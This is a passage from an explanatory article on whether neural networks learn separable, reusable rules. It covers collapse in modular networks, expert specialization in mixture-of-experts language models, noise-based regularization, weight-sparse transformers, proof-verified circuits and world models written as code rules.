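Collapse can start with a small difference between modules. Suppose that modules A and B have equal weight and the correct answer is 10. A gives 6 and B gives 4, so the network's answer is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

Gradient descent reduces the error by giving more weight to A, whose answer is closer to 10, and by adjusting both modules in proportion to their weights. Once A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the correction to A's output is 1.5 times as large as the correction to B's. A then improves faster, which increases its weight again. If the network uses only the highest-scoring module for each input, B gets no correction from the inputs that go to A.

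Module A may do better than module B early on only because of its random starting weights. This advantage can still spread to other rules, because a module that has learned one rule may give better first answers on a similar rule than an untrained module does. The spread can stop if learning the second rule makes A worse at the first, since B then has a chance to do better on one of them.

A common remedy for collapse is load balancing, which adds a penalty for using some modules much more than others. This doesn't guarantee specialisation, because a network can use all its modules equally while every module works on every rule (second row of the table).

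Gondal and colleagues had to prevent a different failure, in which all the signatures and item types become alike and every function accepts every item. They fixed the signatures at random values before training, which encourages the network to produce varied types.

### Experts in language models

The same questions arise in many of today's large language models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. It replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token:

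layer output = g1 × E1(x) + g2 × E2(x) + …

Here x is the token's activations, E1(x) is the first expert's output, and g1 is the weight the router gives that expert, which is 0 if the expert isn't selected. For each token, OLMoE, an open model, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation, not to separate rules.

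Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that most experts have functions narrower than a whole subject such as biology or law. They collected the passages in which an expert contributed most to the model's activations and asked a language model to describe what the expert did. A second language model then used the description to distinguish new passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test.

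One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. An expert in another model helps complete phrases such as "boots and the like". Other experts seem to specialize in a topic, including one in patents and legal documents and another in the administrative geography of Iran.

To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts that should activate 30 of OLMoE's experts and measured each expert's direct contribution to the expected word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. Since only eight experts are active for each token, this shows little more than that the router selected the expert and that it helped. The experts were absent from 80% of prompts written for other experts, but an expert chosen at random would be absent 87.5% of the time. The better evidence for the descriptions is that the router consistently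 selected each expert for its own prompts.

Herbst and colleagues also grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000. They found that experts in late layers looked much more specialised when the clusters were small, and they take this as evidence that the experts have narrow functions. The difference is partly due to the measure, because dividing categories more finely tends to make any two distributions look more different.

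Other results suggest that the router divides the work in several ways at once. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that routing whole sequences tends to group experts by topic, whereas routing each token separately produces finer divisions. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that routing can also depend on language. In its comparison of Hebrew and English text, 56.2% of experts in a Qwen model showed a routing preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

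In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found far less division by subject. They ran three models on exam questions from nine areas, including mathematics, law and medicine. In the layers they describe in detail, the same two to five experts received about 30% to 70% of the routing weight in almost every area. These experts often processed words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

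This can be true even if Herbst and colleagues' descriptions are right, because an expert that handles grammar is useful in every subject. Wang and colleagues may also have overestimated the overlap, because they usually measured routing at the last token of a question, and multiple-choice questions on law and chemistry may well end in the same words.

### Removing an expert

Wang and colleagues also suppressed the widely used experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time:

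| Layer in which they suppressed the experts | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The model clearly depends on these experts, but suppressing them caused general damage. It often failed to answer at all, so the experiment does not show that it lost a particular rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the result with suppressing other experts, such as a random set, so it is unclear how much of the damage would follow from any similar disruption to the layer.

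*EMO* (2026) proposes training a model so that people can use some of its experts without the rest. The router selects a subset of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that subset. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so this encourages groups of experts to specialize by subject. Earlier methods, such as FlexOlmo and BTX, assigned experts to subjects that people had defined in advance. If a group worked without the other experts, a whole subject would be separable from the rest of the model, but a subject contains many rules, and several groups might each learn the same rule.

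Even an expert with a clear description carries out only part of a rule. The expert that closes LaTeX brackets, for example, relies on attention to bring information from earlier tokens about which brackets are open. The router also combines several experts for each token, and each layer has its own set of experts.

An expert that is active on invoices might help to calculate the tax, choose the currency symbol and align the columns, so removing it could damage all three. Editing the network to exempt the first 10 of every purchase from tax might also require changes in other layers, and in whichever experts handle the same tax on till receipts.

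## Training methods and program-like parts that favour separate rules

Dividing a network into modules before training does not guarantee that each module learns its own rule. Some researchers instead train an ordinary network in ways that favour separate rules. Others build a model from small programs that people can read, check and store.

### Noise that makes mixing costly

A brain neuron's activity tends to vary more when the neuron is more active. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether similar noise would separate the functions inside an artificial network. Their network received four numbers and had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. It had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so it could either process each input in a separate channel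 or mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later.

During training, they added random noise to each neuron's activation h:

variance of the noise = constant × |h|^α

With α = 0, every neuron gets equally strong noise, and the trained network mixed its inputs. With α = 1 or 2, the connections settled into four blocks, one for each input. Qian and colleagues then calculated roughly how much error the noise adds, and turned the result into a penalty that has the same effect without any noise:

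penalty = sum over all connections of weight² × |activation of the sending neuron|^α

Mixing can raise this penalty even in a small linear network that copies two inputs through two hidden neurons, with only one input nonzero at a time. With separate channels and weights of 1, the inputs 1 and 0 produce activations of 1 and 0, so the penalty for α = 1 is 1. In a mixed network, the hidden neurons carry (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. Both activations are about 0.71, and each neuron's squared outgoing weights still add up to 1, so the penalty is about 1.41. Weight decay depends only on the weights, so its penalty is the same for both networks.

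When several inputs are nonzero at once, the effect depends on nonlinear neurons. Qian and colleagues could not solve the equations for that case, so the evidence is experimental. Neurons whose output keeps growing with their input separated the functions well, while neurons whose output levels off separated them less clearly. Dropout also produced blocks of connections. Li and Webb used dropout, and it may have contributed to their networks' shared role representation, although a shared representation is different from a block of connections.

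The penalty can also handle a simple mixture of variables. In one version of the task, the network had to rotate two of its inputs by 45 degrees before applying the functions. It did this in the first layer and kept four separate blocks after that. When the rotation came at the end of the task instead, the network did it in the last layer.

However, the number of training examples needed for the blocks to form grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network has to compare examples that are close together in every input. If "close" means within a fifth of each input's range, two inputs give 25 regions to fill with examples and four give 625. A designer who already knew that the functions were separate could avoid this growth by training four small networks.

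### What a modular network learns from partial data

Qian and colleagues also tested whether modular connections help a network generalise. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = exp(−2(x1² + x2²))

The networks trained only on points where both inputs had the same sign. For example, the function is 0.37 at (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), but the training data included no points like the third.

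In the modular network, each input went through its own block before later layers combined the results. Its error was about the same on the unseen points as on the training points, and each block had learned the square of its input, up to a scale factor and an added constant. A fully connected network fitted the training points but did much worse on the unseen ones. So did a bottleneck network, which had the same later layers as the modular one but a fully connected first layer. The results were similar for functions made from random waves.

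In two or three of 20 runs, even the modular network learned a different rule. Its blocks computed something like x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones, and the later layers ignored the sign of the sum. This rule fits all the training points, but at (0.5, −0.5) the two blocks' outputs cancel, and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. Separate parts therefore exclude some wrong rules, but not always all of them.

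The researchers wired these blocks by hand and trained the networks with ordinary weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show that a network made modular by the penalty would generalise as well. The study also didn't test reuse. The functions in the main task were all different. If two had been the same, separate channels would presumably have learned that function twice, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did with addition.

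### Learning a second rule without losing the first

Separate parts might also protect an old rule while a network learns a new one. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to place plants on a circular dial. Each plant had a summer and a winter position, and the rule was a fixed angle between them. A network learned one set of plants, then a second set whose angle was the same, slightly different or very different, before the researchers returned to the first set.

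One design used the same 50 recurrent units for both sets of plants. The other sent each set to its own module of 25 units, and both modules fed a shared output layer. The modules made little difference when the starting weights were large, because such networks keep high-dimensional activations that can represent both tasks. When the starting weights were very small, the activations occupied few dimensions, and the single network lost much of its accuracy on the first set after learning a very different angle, while the modular network retained it.

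Separation therefore helped mainly when dissimilar rules had to share limited space, and it depended on someone telling the network which module to use. Transfer from the first set to the second stayed low in the modular network, so this is evidence that separation protects rules, not that it makes them reusable. The starting weights also affect how training proceeds, so the number of dimensions may not fully explain the result.

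### Transformers with very few connections

Another method limits the number of connections in the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This limit resembles the penalty on links in Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, but it applies to the network's own connections and comes with no guarantee of finding the right variables.

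The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may have other functions too.

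The circuit for closing lists is also small, but it uses a shortcut. The model has to write one bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list is 0.05, and the model treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this error, then found it in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit can therefore be easy to read and yet rely on a heuristic that works only on familiar lengths.

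Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train leading models this way.

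Other work tries to apply sparsity to existing models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's answer. This intervention altered a variable but not the rule for closing quotes. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes splitting a trained model's weight matrices into sparse factors, which is closer to parameter decomposition.

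### Are the small circuits really there?

A search for the smallest working circuit, like any trained mask, may build a function that the complete network never used. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits and then tested for this problem. The model had learned to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she" in sentences such as "when Leo ran, he". Drori searched for a circuit that should not exist, one that would answer "is" for men and "when" for women. A circuit of about 30 parts did so more than 95% of the time, while the circuit for the real task needed about 10 parts.

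Some circuits for sensible tasks also misrepresented the model. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person works equally well. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself separates functions.

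In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time. For each weight, a language model wrote a short description of the text where removal changed the transformer's predictions most. The researchers then tested the description in two ways. Restoring the weight only where the description applied should undo most of the damage, and restoring it only where the description did not apply should undo little. On new text, the descriptions reliably passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training seems to make individual weights more specific, but the descriptions still failed for most weights. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what rule it helps to compute.

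### Learning a circuit, proving it correct and using it again

A stricter approach is to accept a learned part only after proving what it computes. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small networks to learn family relations and relations between points in graphs. Training adjusts the weights and selects which neurons, connections and operations to keep. A program then extracts a logical formula from the trained circuit and tries to prove it equivalent to the target. If the proof succeeds, the circuit goes into a library, and later circuits can use its output as an input.

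One circuit computes whether a person has a father. The extraction program calculated that the circuit's final score lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive score means yes, so the circuit is right for every family that meets the stated conditions, regardless of size. The proof applies to exact arithmetic and does not cover rounding errors.

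The library makes it possible to define a relation by composing another with itself. Let R(x, y) mean that an arrow leads from x to y. Then y is within two arrows of x if

Reach2(x, y) = R(x, y), or R(x, z) and R(z, y) for some z

In the chain A → B → C → D → E, no arrow leads directly from A to C, but Reach2 holds for them because z can be B. Replacing R with Reach2 in the rule gives the relation for up to four arrows. This relation holds for A and E because A reaches C within two arrows and C reaches E within two more. Each repetition doubles the maximum number of arrows without changing the form of the rule.

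For six arrows, one circuit learned a combination of two stored relations:

Reach6(x, y) = Reach4(x, y), or Reach2(x, z) and Reach4(z, y) for some z

The target formula put the four-arrow part before the two-arrow part, but the order makes no difference because any path of six arrows can be split into two followed by four or four followed by two. The proof established this for every finite graph of the permitted kind, which no set of test graphs could do.

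Proof also exposed mistakes that testing had missed. Two circuits for counting arrows made no errors on the validation and test data, but worked only on graphs with at least one point that wasn't red. On the six-arrow task, the ten attempts together answered 97.56% of cases correctly, but only two produced a circuit that passed the proof.

Attempts succeeded 74 times out of 100 on the main tasks and 22 times out of 40 on the supporting tasks. In the 37 successful circuits that had to use stored parts, disabling any one required part increased errors. This is direct evidence of reuse, though the researchers had chosen which parts each task should use and sometimes removed access to the original relations.

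The main limitation is that the checking program already had the target rule, so the network learned to carry out a known rule rather than discover an unknown one. The library should make revision easier, because a new version of Reach2 would also affect the six-arrow circuit. But the circuit would then need a new proof, since its current proof relies on the old version. Hara and Watanabe did not try such a change.

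### World models written as code rules

When nobody knows the rules in advance, a language model can propose them. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, learned the workings of two Atari games as hundreds of short Python programs. One program might encode that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. The collection changes in a cycle:

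1. A language model reads short stretches of play and writes candidate rules.
2. An optimiser gives each rule a weight, choosing the weights that make the observed play most probable.
3. The system deletes every rule whose weight is below a threshold.
4. When the player has produced new observations, the cycle starts again.

The rules combine by multiplication:

probability of an outcome ∝ (rule 1's probability)^(weight 1) × (rule 2's probability)^(weight 2) × …

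Suppose one rule gives an 80% chance that an enemy moves left and a 20% chance that it stays still, while another gives 30% and 70%. With both weights at 1, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.24 for moving left and 0.14 for staying still, so the combined chance of moving left is 63%. If the enemy keeps moving left, the optimiser may halve the second rule's weight, which raises the chance to 72%. At a weight of 0, the second rule has no effect and the chance is 80%. A rule that does not mention the enemy gives every outcome the same probability and leaves the result unchanged.

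The system started from less than a minute of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a planner using the rules collected the key that earns the first points, both in the original level and in a rearranged one with new enemies and ladders. Although it reached its goal in only five of nine attempts on the original level and four of nine on the new one, the transfer is good evidence that the rules are reusable. An earlier system that wrote one large program never got the key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that the benefit comes from dividing the knowledge into small pieces rather than from using code, since a neural network can also have separate parts and code can be written without them.

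In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) present a system in which every rule has an explicit condition and effect. A rule for the player's movement applies only when the player tries to move, and predicts only the player's position. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, the system adjusts the weights of those two movement rules but not the weight of the rule for the player's inventory. After a single episode in a survival game, the system predicted the game better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

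Someone can revise such a model by rewriting a few lines of code, but the same rule may appear in more than one program. If two programs both predict that zombies chase the player and only one is rewritten, the other still shifts the model's prediction toward the old rule. The weights also depend on one another, so changing one rule may require refitting the weights of the others.

Both systems are also given their basic variables. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used an object detector that they had to adapt for each game, and Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game so that it lists every object and its properties. The rules are in code outside any neural network, so these systems are an alternative to finding rules in weights.

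### How the routes compare

| Route | Separable | Reusable | Independently revisable | Scale and cost | Variables known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-motivated penalty | Separate blocks of connections, but no ablation test | No test | No test | Tiny networks, with data needs that grow exponentially | Mostly, though it can undo a simple mixture |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits, some of doubtful accuracy | No direct test | No test of changing a rule | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation | No |
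| Verified circuits | Yes, as stored parts | Yes, with reuse planned by the researchers | Plausible, but no test | Small circuits, each with a costly proof | Yes, along with the target rule |
| Code rules | Yes, unless rules overlap | Yes, in rearranged game levels | Yes in principle, by editing or reweighting | Two Atari games and one survival game | Yes |

Weight-sparse training requires the least advance knowledge, but there is only weak evidence that it produces rules that can be revised. Verified circuits and code rules are much easier to change, largely because people supplied the variables. None of these methods has yet found its own variables in raw data and then passed all three tests.

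### Does chosen structure lose to scale?

A common objection is that structure chosen by people helps while data are scarce but holds a system back as data and computation grow. Pong, the other Atari game, fits this pattern. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The code rules and planner scored −12.3, ahead of a standard learning method called PPO, which scored −21 after 100,000 steps. But PPO overtook them after more than a million steps and reached +17 after 20 million. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, PPO still had no points after 20 million steps.

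The objection is weaker against training pressures, because a penalty on noisy connections or a limit on their number doesn't specify what the parts should be. A network trained this way can still learn a task that has no separate functions. But sparse training shows that even a general preference for separation can have significant drawbacks.

Defenders of separate rules can reply that accuracy and ease of revision are different goals. A shop may accept a slightly less accurate sales forecast if it can change the tax rule overnight and know that prices will stay the same. Training a network for accuracy alone does little to make such isolated changes possible.

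The reply does not justify every loss of accuracy, because someone can also change a large model's behaviour with a prompt or further training. Separate rules need to make changes more reliable than those methods do, or possible with fewer resources. None of these studies made that comparison. Researchers could do so by giving a modular system and a large ordinary model the same changed rule, then measuring the resources used, how accurately each system applies the rule's consequences, and how much its other answers get worse.

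Structure and scale can also work together. Large language models wrote the code rules in both game systems, and a better model should write better rules. Such a system can use a large network's broad knowledge to write a rule while keeping the rule in code that a person can find and change.
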